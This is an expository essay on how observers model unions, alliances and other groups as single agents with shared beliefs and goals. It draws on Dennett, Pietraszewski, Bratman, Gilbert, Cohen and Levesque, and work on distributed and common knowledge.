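# How Agents Represent Groups and Coalitions as Units with Shared Beliefs and Goals

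## What it means to model a group as one agent

A group-agent model predicts what several agents will do by treating them as one agent with a single set of beliefs, a single goal and a single plan. People use such models in ordinary speech when they say that a company wants to enter a market or that a government thinks its neighbour is bluffing. Economists use them when they specify what a trade union is trying to maximise, and AI researchers build them into programs that must anticipate an opposing team. The main alternative is a member-by-member model, in which the observer attributes separate beliefs and goals to each member and works out the group's behaviour from those.

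Suppose a firm's three workers, Ana, Ben and Carla, have formed a union. Ana and Ben want higher pay, while Carla would rather have shorter hours. Their contract is about to run out. They will decide by majority vote whether to accept the firm's offer, and they will strike if they reject it. The union is a coalition, meaning a set of agents who coordinate their actions, usually in dealing with others outside the set. To decide what to offer, the firm's manager needs some idea of how the three will respond.

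### Three models of the same union

The manager could consider Ana, Ben and Carla separately. She would ask what each wants and what each believes about the firm's finances, then predict their three votes and count them.

She could also ignore minds altogether and rely on the label "union" and the behaviour she associates with it, such as striking. If three in ten expired contracts in her industry have ended in a strike, she puts the chance at 30%. This rule takes almost no effort to use, and she can refine it ("unions strike when the offer is below inflation"). It gives her little help with an offer that no union in her records has received, such as a four-day week.

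Or she could picture the union as one mind that believes the firm can afford a rise, wants higher pay, and plans to refuse the first offer and threaten a strike. She can then work out how the union would respond to the four-day week by asking whether it serves that goal.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how AI programs predict one another, describes a similar divide in one family of planning methods. In these methods, a "sub-intentional" model goes straight from what an observer has seen to the probabilities of the next action, much like the manager's label. An "intentional" model contains an agent with its own beliefs about its surroundings and other agents.

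The manager predicts that Carla will vote against a deal that only raises pay, because Carla wants to be home by four. In making this prediction, the manager uses theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs, goals and intentions. Modelling the union as one mind means applying the same ability to a group.

### The working vocabulary

The manager cannot see the union's goal, so she has to infer it from what the union does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after an action is proportional to its probability before the action, multiplied by the probability of the action given that goal. Suppose she starts out thinking the union is equally likely to want higher pay or shorter hours. She offers two extra days of holiday and the union refuses. She thinks a union that wants higher pay would refuse this offer 80% of the time, and one that wants shorter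 hours would refuse it 20% of the time. The probability that the goal is pay is now (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

To get from a goal to an action she needs expected utility, the value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Say that a successful strike is worth 10 to the union, a failed one −2, and the firm's current offer 3. If the union gives a strike a 40% chance of success, striking has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8, and the union should take the offer. At a 50% chance the figure is 4, and it should strike. The goal is the same in both cases and only the belief has moved, which is why a group-agent model needs both. (Whether one scale of value can stand for several people at all depends on how their preferences fit together.)

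In a game, in the technical sense, each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. For example, the firm makes an offer, and the union accepts or strikes. This game has two players if the manager models the union as one agent, and four if she models it as three separate agents. The four-player game includes moves that the two-player game lacks, such as an offer to Ben alone.

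The number of players we count also affects how we judge outcomes. A contract is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Suppose a contract gives a 3% rise and a 38-hour week. The firm would prefer a 5% rise and a 40-hour week, because the extra hours more than cover the extra pay. If the parties are the firm and a union that wants pay, the switch benefits both, so the first contract was not Pareto-optimal. If Carla is also a party, the switch leaves someone worse off. In *The Analysis of Union Behavior*, a survey of economists' work on unions, Farber (1984) explicitly measures efficiency by the firm's profit and the objective of the union as a whole, and notes that effects on the distribution within the union might call for a different definition.

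A group has a common belief when everyone in it believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Many accounts of joint intention, an intention that several agents hold to do something together, require common belief or something like it. If Ana announces Friday's walkout with Ben and Carla in the room, the three have a common belief about the date. If each instead learns the date from a separate private message, all three still believe it, but Ben cannot be sure that Carla expects him to turn up, so he may stay at his desk. A model that ascribes the belief "we walk out on Friday" to their union as a whole does not distinguish the two cases.

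### What the single mind saves

If the union grows to five members, and each has one of four possible goals (pay, hours, job security or safety), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations of goals. A manager who applies Bayes' rule to all of them has to revise 1,024 probabilities after every meeting. If she models the union as one agent with a single goal, she revises only four. With ten members there are more than a million combinations, but the group-agent model still has only four possible goals.

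That comparison slightly overstates the group model's advantage. If the five members decide independently, the manager can keep four probabilities for each, twenty numbers in all, without listing the combinations. But independence is a poor assumption about a union, whose members talk to one another and deliberately act together. Albrecht and Stone point out more generally that separate models cannot capture correlation between the choices of agents who act partly at random, and that this is one case where an observer may do better with a model of the whole group.

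Treating the members as one agent does not by itself reduce the computation needed to model them. If each of five members can take any of four actions on a given day, the merged agent has 1,024 possible joint actions, and the number grows exponentially as members join. Albrecht and Stone point out that this simple merger may scale poorly for this reason. Modelling the group takes less computation when the observer knows something about how it is organised, such as a shared goal, fixed roles, a plan agreed beforehand, or a way of splitting a large task into smaller ones. Most of the 1,024 joint actions then make no sense as parts of any plan, and the observer can ignore them. Knowing how the group is organised also helps the observer interpret actions that mean little individually. If one worker orders placards, another rings the local newspaper and a third asks the bank about an overdraft,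 these look like errands when considered separately, but they suggest a strike when considered as the work of a team.

An intermediate option is to divide a large group into smaller ones whose members' choices are correlated, and to model each smaller group as a unit. A manager who thinks the drivers act together and the office staff act together can keep one goal for each group, which gives sixteen combinations of goals.

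### What it costs

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a useful account of the trade-off involved, though its subject is belief in general rather than groups. Dennett shows several frames of 900 dots, each made from the same design of black and white bars but with a different amount of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits when there is little noise, but the list grows with the noise until this method saves nothing. Dennett considers a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one.

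He then imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both can get rich. Which method is better depends on how quickly one can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort one can spend on calculation.

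A manager who models the union as a single mind is in Jones's position, with Carla as the noise. As long as Ana and Ben vote together, Carla's disagreement never changes a result, so the manager can safely ignore it. But unlike the random dots, which don't respond to bets, union members respond to offers. If the firm proposes a generous rise with longer hours, Carla might persuade Ben, who has just had a child, to vote it down with her. Ana might lose heart in the second week of the strike and go back to work. The firm might quietly promise Ben a supervisor's post in return for his vote. Disagreement, defection and side deals all take place between members, or between one member and an outsider, and a single-mind model doesn't represent members separately. The manager can use it to account for an unexpected result afterwards but not to predict one, and won't think of making the offer to Ben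 or of guarding against a rival who does.

A strike in Portland, Oregon, illustrates the risk. The City of Portland Professional Workers Union represents 800 city staff, who went on strike on 9 November 2026. The union and the city reached a tentative agreement early on Tuesday 1 December. According to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026), the agreement offered a 3% cost-of-living rise in the first year, a further 1% for workers below the top of their pay scale and 1.5% for those with more than ten years' service. On Wednesday the members rejected it, with over 83% voting against on a turnout of 91%, by the union's count (City of Portland Professional Workers Union, *CPPW members resoundingly reject City's tentative agreement; strike continues into Day 25*, 2026).

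An observer who treated the union as one agent, and took the tentative agreement as that agent's consent, would have expected the strike to end. But the members rejected the agreement by a wide margin. An observer who also modeled the union as one agent, but gave it the members' stated goal of pay that keeps up with living costs and with other city unions, would have predicted Wednesday's result correctly. The first observer's mistake was to infer the group's mind from what its representatives did. A crude member-by-member model could also have failed. OPB spoke to a water quality analyst who had worked for the city for more than twenty years and was the sort of employee the long-service rise was meant for. He was voting no because the deal fell short of what comparable unions had.

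### Being an agent and being predictable as one

Economists had a version of this argument in the 1940s. John Dunlop held that an economic theory of a trade union has to assume that the union maximises something, typically the total wage bill. Arthur Ross answered that no maximising principle would explain union wage policy, because the policy resulted from political pressures inside the union, where workers differ among themselves and leaders care most about the organisation's survival. Farber agrees with Dunlop that the assumption is fruitful, but agrees with Ross that a union's objective comes from its internal politics. He also shows how easily an observer can ascribe the wrong objective to a union. In the studies he reviews, unions appear to give employment a good deal of weight relative to wages, but the same contracts could result if the unions had wanted higher wages and employers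 had successfully resisted.

Whether it is useful to treat a union as an agent is a different question from whether it is one, with beliefs and goals that are really its own. The usual starting point for relating the two questions is Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the procedure. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The predictions are often coarse. In a typical chess position, the stance may narrow a great many legal moves to half a dozen plausible ones. A manager who applies it to a union might predict that a 1% offer will fail, but not which day the pickets will go up.

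Beliefs and goals can be attributed to anything, so Dennett asks whether attributing them lets us predict more than we already could. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to remain there. This description predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we could predict that without it. Some group models fail the same test. If a manager explains every strike by the union's wish to strike, and every settlement by its wish to settle, her explanations won't help her predict what the union will do next year.

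He also considers Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. He thinks they would still miss that a broker can order 500 shares with many different finger movements and have the same effect on the market. Similarly, someone who could foresee every vote by Ana, Ben and Carla might never notice that the union would respond the same way if another worker who wanted higher pay replaced Ben.

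Dennett argues that being a believer is just being a system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts. On his view, a group that is reliably predicted this way therefore has beliefs. Others distinguish more sharply between useful ascriptions and true ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* grants that false ascriptions can explain a great deal, as false theories sometimes do, but treats explanatory power as some evidence that the ascriptions are true.

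The weaker view suits an observer who has seen little of a group's behavior. If three strangers each turn down the same badly paid job, "they want more money" predicts their refusals as well as it would for a union, though the strangers have never met. The difference could show if the employer then offered one of them a better wage on condition that she kept quiet about it. A stranger would have no reason to refuse on the others' account, whereas a union member might refuse or tell the rest. Dennett could fairly reply that reliable prediction has to cover such offers, so the strangers were never a single believer by his own test. But an employer who has seen only the three refusals can't tell from them whether the three are strangers or a union.

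A group can also be very hard to predict despite having a good claim to be an agent, as may happen with a union that has a constitution, elected officers and binding votes in a year when its members are evenly split. Similarly, Dennett allows that when a person holds contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs that person has.

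## What makes several agents a group with a shared goal

Three people who turn down the same badly paid job may be strangers or a union, so acting alike isn't enough to make them a group. Researchers have given two main accounts of what else is needed. In one, we see people as a group when we expect them to take one another's side in a conflict. In the other, we see them as a group when we think they intend to do something together. Usually both conditions hold, but two rebel armies can fight the same government for years without planning anything jointly, and two people can paint a house together without being in conflict with anyone.

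### Taking sides

Pietraszewski (2022), in *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, asks what an engineer would have to put into a robot for it to recognise a group. He argues that the usual definitions help little, because words such as "obligation", "support" and "we" mean nothing to a machine that doesn't already have the concept. He instead tries to define groups in conflict by who imposes costs on whom.

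He starts with A attacking B, where an attack is anything that leaves the victim worse off. For example, A might be a child who takes B's ball. A third agent, C, can then become involved as an attacker or a victim, and the other party to this second attack can be A or B, which gives exactly four possibilities.

| Pattern | Second attack | On the playground | Who forms a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | C attacks B | C trips B as he runs after A | A and C |
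| Defense | C attacks A | C snatches the ball back from A | B and C |
| Generalization | A attacks C | A takes C's ball as well | B and C |
| Displacement | B attacks C | B is afraid of A, so he hits C | A and C |

In every row, one child takes part in both attacks and the other two form the group. On this theory, thinking of two agents as a group means expecting that each will join the other's attacks and avenge the other's injuries, and that anyone who fights one of them may also attack the other.

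One incident doesn't show that B and C are a group. C may snatch the ball back because she thinks stealing is wrong, and she might do so for anyone. Pietraszewski therefore uses the word "group" only for agents who fill all four pairs of roles, or whom others expect to fill them. If C never backs B in any other way, the observer should stop thinking of them as a group. He suggests that people see agents who fill only some of the roles as partly a group, which could explain why some collections of people seem more group-like than others.

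An observer who knows who belongs to which group can predict the next move. If C is A's friend, alliance and displacement become likely, and the other two patterns become less likely. A can make the same prediction, so he will be more willing to take the ball when his own friend is watching than when B's friend is.

The slots A, B and C can also hold whole sets of agents. Pietraszewski thinks this lets people represent Germany and Japan as one side in the Second World War, and Britain and the United States as the other, without working out what millions of individuals did. This comes close to a group-agent model, since everyone in a slot does the same thing. But the slot contains no beliefs, and no goal apart from the fight. A manager who used only this theory could predict that Ben will be angry if she sacks Ana, but not which pay offer would satisfy them both.

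People do attribute minds to groups, and Boyer's commentary on the article, *Beyond folk-sociology*, suggests why. Describing how even four people interact requires tracking what each thinks the others think, whereas treating a village or a nation as an agent lets people use the psychology they already apply to individuals. Boyer considers this a misleading metaphor for large groups. For example, as more people wear ethnic dress, the disadvantages of not wearing it grow, so still more people put it on. Onlookers instead conclude that members have become more convinced of their group's worth.

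### Groups without enemies

Several commentators deny that conflict makes a group. In *Psychological and actual group formation*, Elad-Strenger and Kessler argue that people recognise groups by mutual support, and that a team with a common task is a group even if nobody attacks it. They also point out that members of a group fight each other, and that groups often punish their own members more harshly than outsiders. An observer who treated every attack as a boundary between groups would wrongly split such a group in two. Elad-Strenger and Kessler also note that police officers and police dogs defend each other, yet people rarely think of the dogs as members of the police.

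Pietraszewski accepts that his theory covers only conflict and that cooperation will need further building blocks, so the team with a common task is not a counterexample. The police dog and the quarrels inside groups are bigger problems for the theory because they involve conflict.

The list of four patterns also has gaps. Levine and Philpot, in a commentary on conciliation's role in conflict, draw on studies of security-camera footage of real fights, in which bystanders are much more likely to calm things down than to escalate them. A bystander who steps between A and B attacks neither, so none of the four patterns applies. Ho, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Compassion within conflict*, question the displacement pattern. If A attacks B and B then attacks C, C may be A's ally, but C may also have nothing to do with A, or A may have provoked B to make B attack C.

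Qi, Vul and colleagues, in *Triadic conflict "primitives" can be reduced to welfare trade-off ratios*, propose that all four patterns follow from how much each agent values the others' welfare. They write A's utility as

u_A = v_A + λ_AB × v_B,

where v_A and v_B are what A and B each get, and λ_AB is the weight A puts on B's welfare. If λ_AB is 0.5, A will give up 1 so that B can gain 3, because −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. If λ_AB is −0.5, A will give up 1 to make B lose 3, because −1 + (−0.5) × (−3) = 0.5.

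When A attacks B, we learn that λ_AB is negative. In alliance and displacement, B and C also clash, so λ_BC is negative too. Qi and colleagues then use structural balance theory, an older theory of social networks in which relations among three parties tend to settle so that the product of their signs is positive. With two negative signs, the third must be positive, so A and C value each other. In generalization and defense, A and C clash, so B and C value each other. These are the same pairs as Pietraszewski's. The formula also covers three friends who have never fought anyone, since the product of three positive signs is positive.

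This proposal has limits too. Qi and colleagues point out that the members of the United States Congress form a group of some kind, though many of them would gladly harm one another. Radkani, Thomas and Saxe, who make a similar proposal in *Advantages and limitations of representing groups in terms of recursive utilities*, add that the weights need not be equal, since C might always side with A though A would never side with C. Alliances can also depend on the issue. Hunters and environmentalists may join forces to keep wild land open to the public while opposing each other on animal rights, which a single number for how much hunters value environmentalists would not capture.

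An experiment by Lau, Pouncy and others, which Cikara describes in *Latent structure learning as an alternative computation for group inference*, shows that people can infer groups without seeing anyone help or harm anyone else. Participants gave their positions on political issues, guessed the positions of three strangers, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Two of the strangers, A and B, agreed with the participant equally often. The experiment varied the answers of the third, C, so that B clustered either with the participant or only with C. Participants then chose A or B as an ally on an undisclosed issue. They chose B more often when C's answers had put B in their cluster, even when explicit labels assigned B to the other group.

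Participants therefore grouped the strangers by how the strangers' answers fitted together, and not only by how much each stranger agreed with the participants themselves. But similar opinions don't amount to a shared goal, because people who answer a survey alike may have no plans to act on their views. Mutual concern doesn't either, because friends can wish each other well without having any project in common.

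### Intending something together

In *Shared Intentionality and the Representation of Groups*, Phillips treats intention as central to what makes people a group. Several people who jog along a trail at the same time may all want to get fit, but they aren't jogging together unless each intends that they jog together. He relies on experiments in which people watched others move in synchrony. Viewers tended to see the others as more of a group only when they thought the synchrony came from a shared intention. Phillips concludes that people regard synchrony as depending on the intention, so the intention is closer than synchrony to the core of what they mean by a group.

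Pietraszewski imagines people waiting for a bus when someone drives past and throws a stone at one of them. If the others throw stones back, he thinks, they become more of a group than they were. Phillips supposes that everyone at the stop throws a stone at the same instant. He thinks people would call them a group only if they thought each person intended that they attack the driver together.

Pietraszewski also considers intentions important, but his reason is that they help us predict who will fill which role. Someone who hits A once because he enjoys a fight is not B's ally, since he won't stand by B next time. Both authors would therefore look at much the same evidence, but they disagree about what it is evidence for. The experiments Phillips cites don't settle the disagreement, because they concern people moving together, and he extends the result to attacks by analogy. A more direct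 test would be to show people two agents who always back each other in fights, make clear that the two have never planned anything, and ask whether they are a group.

Knowing whether people intended to act together helps an observer predict what they will do next. If the people at the bus stop each acted alone, they will probably get on their buses. If they meant to act together, one may write down the number plate while another rings the police, and they may wait for each other.

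### What infants and animals expect

Infants expect people to take sides. Pun and Baron review several experiments on this in *Developmental antecedents of representing "group" behavior*. At six months, infants who watched two agents compete expected the one with more companions to win. At nine months, after seeing members of two groups clash, they expected an uninvolved member of one group to push a member of the other off a platform. At 16 months, after seeing two agents from opposing groups fight, they were more surprised when the agents' companions cooperated than when the companions fought.

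These results fit the roles in Pietraszewski's theory, but they don't show that infants understand groups in terms of those roles. Pun and Baron note that cues such as moving in synchrony may be enough to trigger these expectations. If so, infants first work out who belongs together and then predict who will side with whom. Infants also have expectations about groups when nobody is fighting. At about 17 months, they expect members of a group to help each other. At 18 months, they expect insiders and outsiders to be treated equally when there is enough for everyone, and insiders to get priority when there isn't.

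Some monkeys also keep track of alliances. Perry, Barrett and Manson reported in *White-faced capuchin monkeys show triadic awareness in their choice of allies* (2004) that a capuchin looking for help in a fight tends to approach monkeys that outrank its opponent and get on better with it than with the opponent. To do this, it has to take account of how two other monkeys relate to each other. Phillips notes that baboons can keep track of groups that change from one conflict to the next.

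He suggests there may be two concepts of a group. Young children and some primates may have a "thin" one, which they apply by noticing who hits and chases whom. Human adults also have a "thick" one, centered on shared intentions. This would explain how a baboon can follow alliances without understanding joint plans. Researchers disagree about whether any animals besides humans make joint plans. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many comparative studies have concluded that only humans do, while other researchers think chimpanzees and orangutans may also form joint commitments. If they do, it is unclear why they have not developed human-like tools and institutions.

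### Four accounts of a shared goal

People's goals can match without being shared. When it rains, everyone in a park wants to be dry, but each person wants this for himself, and they may compete for shelter if it is small. People can also want the same outcome, as when three strangers all hope that one firm will raise its wages. A goal is joint, or shared in the full sense, when each agent intends that they bring it about together and this is common belief among them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a joint goal similarly: each participant has the goal that they act together, and they know together that they both have it.

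Philosophers disagree about what it is to intend that "we" do something. John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) contains the best-known example. People are sitting in different parts of a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends only to get there himself. In a second case, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Since the movements are the same, Searle locates the difference in the dancers' minds. Each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this", and her intention to run derives from it. Similarly, someone stirring a sauce while a friend pours may think "I am stirring" only because she first thinks "we are making hollandaise".

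Searle holds that a we-intention cannot be broken down into "I" intentions plus beliefs about other people. He also holds that it exists in individual minds, since society consists only of individuals, and that a person can have one by mistake. We-intentions are therefore a poor guide to whether a group exists. If Ben walks out on Friday thinking "we are striking" while Ana and Carla stay at their desks, he has a we-intention that nobody shares.

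Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), and later work, builds the shared intention out of individual ones that refer to each other. You and I share an intention to paint a house when three conditions hold:

1. Each of us intends that we paint it.
2. Each intends that we do so by way of the other's intention as well as our own, and by plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

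Bratman's second condition rules out cases where I force you into the boot of a car so that we both go to New York. The parties' plans must fit together, but they don't have to be identical. If we are painting a house and you want cheap paint while I want paint from a particular shop, we can buy that shop's cheap paint. If you insist on painting it all red and I insist on all blue, our plans don't fit together, and we are not cooperating even if the house gets painted. Bratman also requires the parties to respond to each other as they act and to be willing to help each other do their parts.

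One objection is that I can't intend something that isn't mine to decide, and whether we paint the house depends partly on you. David Velleman answers with a conditional offer. I say that I will if you will, you say that you will, and your statement settles the matter for both of us. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden object that accounts like Bratman's are too broad. They think the players in many games can meet the conditions without cooperating, since each simply does what is best for himself given what the others do, and everyone knows it. Stephen Butterfill objects that the account requires intentions about intentions, while very young children seem to do things together before they understand other minds well enough to have them.

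Margaret Gilbert's account of shared goals centers on how the parties are bound to each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she argues that people acquire a shared goal by openly expressing their readiness to be jointly committed to it. It can be enough for one person to ask "Shall we?" and the other to say "Sure." Each then owes it to the other to do her part and may rebuke the other for failing to, and neither can end the commitment alone. Gilbert thinks this holds even when someone agreed under pressure, because the obligation is not a moral one.

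Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but denies that acting together requires them. Two people can sing a duet after each has announced that she may stop whenever she likes. Conversely, two people who make an insincere agreement may have obligations to each other even though neither intends to keep it.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had a practical reason for defining joint goals, which was to design computer programs that work in teams. A sensible agent gives up a goal once she believes that she has achieved it, or that she never will. In a team, this leaves her partners working for nothing. *Teamwork* (1991) therefore defines a joint persistent goal. Agents have a joint persistent goal to bring about p, for a reason q, when they mutually believe that:

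1. p is not yet true;
2. each of them wants p to become true;
3. each will keep p as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q no longer holds.

An agent has a weak goal to achieve p if she believes p is still to be achieved and wants to achieve it. She also has one if she has privately concluded that p is already true, impossible or no longer worthwhile, and her goal is to make this mutually believed in the team.

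Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla jointly aim for a pay rise, and Ana hears from the firm's accountant that the firm is bankrupt. She may stop trying to get the rise, but she is now committed to telling Ben and Carla. Cohen and Levesque include this commitment in their definition of the agents' goals, whether or not the agents feel obliged. An observer can also look for Ana's message as a sign of a shared goal, since sending it won't get anyone a rise.

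### The business graduates

Searle's hardest case for other accounts is about business school graduates who have learned that the best way to help humanity is to pursue their own interests. Each sets out to get rich in order to help humanity. Each also believes that the others are doing the same, and that the others believe this about him. In a second version, they meet on graduation day and make a solemn pact to help humanity this way. Searle thinks they have a collective intention only in the second version.

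He aimed the example at Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. Their *We-Intentions* (1988) required roughly that each person intends to do his part, believes that the others will do theirs and that success is possible, and believes that the others think so too. The graduates who made no pact seem to meet these conditions. They don't meet Gilbert's, because they have made no joint commitment, or Cohen and Levesque's, because a graduate who stops believing in the plan has no reason to tell the others.

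The pact creates a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, and a joint persistent goal if the graduates also agree to keep each other informed. For Bratman, they have no shared intention if they made the pact without meaning it, and even if they did mean it, he would ask whether they are prepared to adjust their plans to one another.

Watching the graduates at work would tell us almost nothing about whether they had made a pact, because each runs his own business in both versions. The difference appears when something goes wrong. Suppose one of them discovers that his very profitable company is making people poorer. Without a pact, he may quietly change course, but with one we would expect him to tell the others, and perhaps to ask them to release him. If he left business to work for a charity without telling them, they could accuse him of breaking the agreement, odd as that would sound.

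### Two people walking side by side

Two friends out for a walk can look just like two strangers who happen to keep the same pace. Gilbert distinguishes the two cases by what happens when one person draws ahead. If they are friends, the one behind can call out "slow down", and the one in front should apologise or explain, whereas a stranger has no standing to complain. A friend will also say so before turning off, which a stranger wouldn't do.

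Bratman and Gilbert may disagree about two strangers on a dark street who stay close to each other for safety. Each can see what the other is doing, but neither has spoken. If each intends that they keep together by way of the other's intention, and each adjusts her pace to the other's, Bratman can say that they share an intention to walk together. Gilbert would want some sign, such as a nod, that both were ready to be bound. Without it, she thinks, either may walk away and the other has no grounds for complaint.

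Suppose two women are walking side by side at night, and one waits while the other ties her shoelace. Her waiting is some evidence that they share a goal, but she might also wait because she is afraid to walk on alone. It would be better evidence in daylight, when she gains nothing by waiting. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since a polite stranger may wait and a couple in the middle of a quarrel may not. If one walker complains when the other doesn't wait, that is better evidence of a shared goal, because politeness is less likely to explain it.

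### An alliance against a common enemy

The two views of what a group is lead to different conclusions about a case Pietraszewski describes, in which two populations on opposite sides of a civil war both come under attack from a larger enemy. If they take each other's side against the invader, he counts them as a group for that purpose, though they were not one before the attack. Under all four accounts of shared intention, the fighting is not enough by itself to make them a group, because each population may want the invader gone and fight for that end without any agreement or common plan.

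Even help between agents is weak evidence that they share a goal. Suppose A and C are both at war with B, and extend Qi and colleagues' formula so that A's utility also includes λ_AC × v_C. Let A care nothing for C (λ_AC = 0) and dislike B (λ_AB = −0.5). Giving C weapons means a direct loss of 1 for A, a gain of 4 for C and a loss of 4 for B. For A this is worth −1 + 0 × 4 + (−0.5) × (−4) = 1, so A sends the weapons. A does this only to hurt B, though an observer might conclude that A values C. A gift of food with the same direct loss to A and the same gain to C, but no harm to B, would be worth −1 to A, so A would not send it.

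An observer therefore learns more from choices in which A's own interest in defeating B points the other way, or doesn't matter:

- B offers A a separate peace on terms that are good for A and bad for C. An A that merely has the same enemy will accept if the terms are better than fighting on. An A with a joint goal will refuse, or consult C first.
- A learns that B's army has already gone home, while C is still paying for troops to guard the border. The news would save C money and gain A nothing. If they have a joint persistent goal, A will tell C.
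- A and C could attack the same bridge or one bridge each. Allies with a joint plan will divide the bridges between them, and if one attack fails, the other ally may change its own plans to make up for it.

Agents can pass any of these tests without sharing a goal. A may refuse the separate peace because it doesn't trust B, or share the news because it hopes for a favour later. Two armies can end up at different bridges because each has watched where the other was going. The evidence for a shared goal is stronger when A gives up something it values and C could not have found out if A had let it down.

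Even an explicit agreement may cover less than an observer assumes. In December 1941, Germany and Japan promised not to make a separate peace with the United States or Britain. But Japan had signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union that April, and it never joined Germany's war against the Soviets, which began in June. An observer who assumed that the two countries shared the goal of defeating each other's enemies would have wrongly expected Japan to attack Siberia.

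## What it means for a group to believe something

Two allied armies can fight for the same victory but disagree about how close the enemy is to surrendering. An observer who knows a group's shared goal therefore can't infer from it what the group believes, or whether it believes anything as a group. "The union believes the firm can afford a pay rise" might mean that most members believe it, that all of them do, or that it is common belief among them. It might also mean that the members' combined information implies it, or that the union has accepted it as its official view.

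Suppose the manager wants to know whether Ana, Ben and Carla's union believes that the firm can afford a 5% pay rise. On Monday, Ana and Ben believe it and Carla doesn't. On Tuesday, Carla reads about the firm's profits in the newspaper and changes her mind, but tells nobody. On Wednesday the three meet, and each says that the firm can afford the rise. On Thursday they vote to make this the union's position in the talks. All week, Ana has known that the firm couldn't afford the rise without its largest customer, and Ben has known that this customer is about to leave. Neither has told the other.

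| What "the union believes it" means | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most members believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All members believe it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is a common belief | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is the official view | No | No | No | Yes |
| What they know between them implies it | No, it implies the opposite | No, the opposite | No, the opposite | No, the opposite |

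Each row helps the manager predict something different. Monday's majority is enough for her to predict that a 2% offer will probably lose a vote. From Wednesday, each member can expect the other two to hold out, which makes a strike easier to organise. From Thursday, she can expect whoever speaks for the union to argue that 5% is affordable, even if that person has private doubts. If Ana and Ben ever tell each other what they privately believe, the union may settle for much less.

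### What the members know between them

Computer scientists use the term distributed knowledge for what Ana and Ben know between them. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a study of networked computers, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. This is the weakest kind of group knowledge in their hierarchy. The stronger levels are "someone knows", "everyone knows", "everyone knows that everyone knows" and so on, up to common knowledge. Each level implies all the levels below it. The levels are equivalent if the computers share one memory and all their knowledge comes from it, but they differ when each computer has its own memory.

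A group doesn't act on distributed knowledge until someone combines what its members know. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which several programs wait for one another and none can proceed. The network as a whole has the information that it is deadlocked, even if no single computer does, and a detection program finds the deadlock by collecting that information in one place.

They use a well-known puzzle to show why the upper levels matter too. Alice and Bob are playing with some other children, and only those two have muddy foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own, so everyone knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and asks whether any of them can prove they are muddy. They all say no. When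 he asks again, Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. So she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement, although it only told them something they both already knew.

*Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2023) argues that a group knows at least its common knowledge and at most its distributed knowledge. Crescenzi adds that the upper limit depends on how well the members reason. In his example, the world is in one of two states. Bob knows when it is in the first. When it is in the second, he doesn't know which state it is in, and he fails to notice that his ignorance rules out the first. Carol has no information, but she reasons perfectly. If Bob tells her everything he knows and doesn't say that the world is in the first state, she can conclude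 that it is in the second. The standard formula for distributed knowledge misses her conclusion because it keeps every state that both of them consider possible.

Pooling works less well for beliefs because, unlike known facts, which are all true, they can contradict each other. Suppose Ana believes that the firm can pay 5% but couldn't without its largest customer, and Ben believes that this customer is leaving. The union's pooled beliefs are then inconsistent. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) avoids this by pooling what the agents have observed instead of what they have concluded. The group perspective contains everything that any member sees, along with remembered values for anything that nobody can see now. Lorini (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, merges the members' stores of beliefs and measures how strongly the group believes a conclusion by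 how much information could be removed before the conclusion no longer followed.

### Members' beliefs and joint acceptance

The philosophical dispute is mostly about whether a group's belief is anything more than the beliefs of its members. On summative accounts, it isn't. In the simplest version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Anthony Quinton's *Social Objects* (1975), "the union believes it" means "all or most of the members believe it". A more complex version also requires the members to have common knowledge of this. Ana, Ben and Carla's union meets the simple condition from Monday but the complex one only from Wednesday.

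Juries are a hard case for both versions. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses a jury that has heard hearsay pointing to the defendant's guilt. The rules exclude hearsay, and the rest of the evidence favours the defendant, so the jurors jointly accept that he is innocent, though none of them believes it. An observer who predicted the verdict from the jurors' private beliefs would get it wrong. A summativist can reply that the jury has delivered a verdict without forming a belief.

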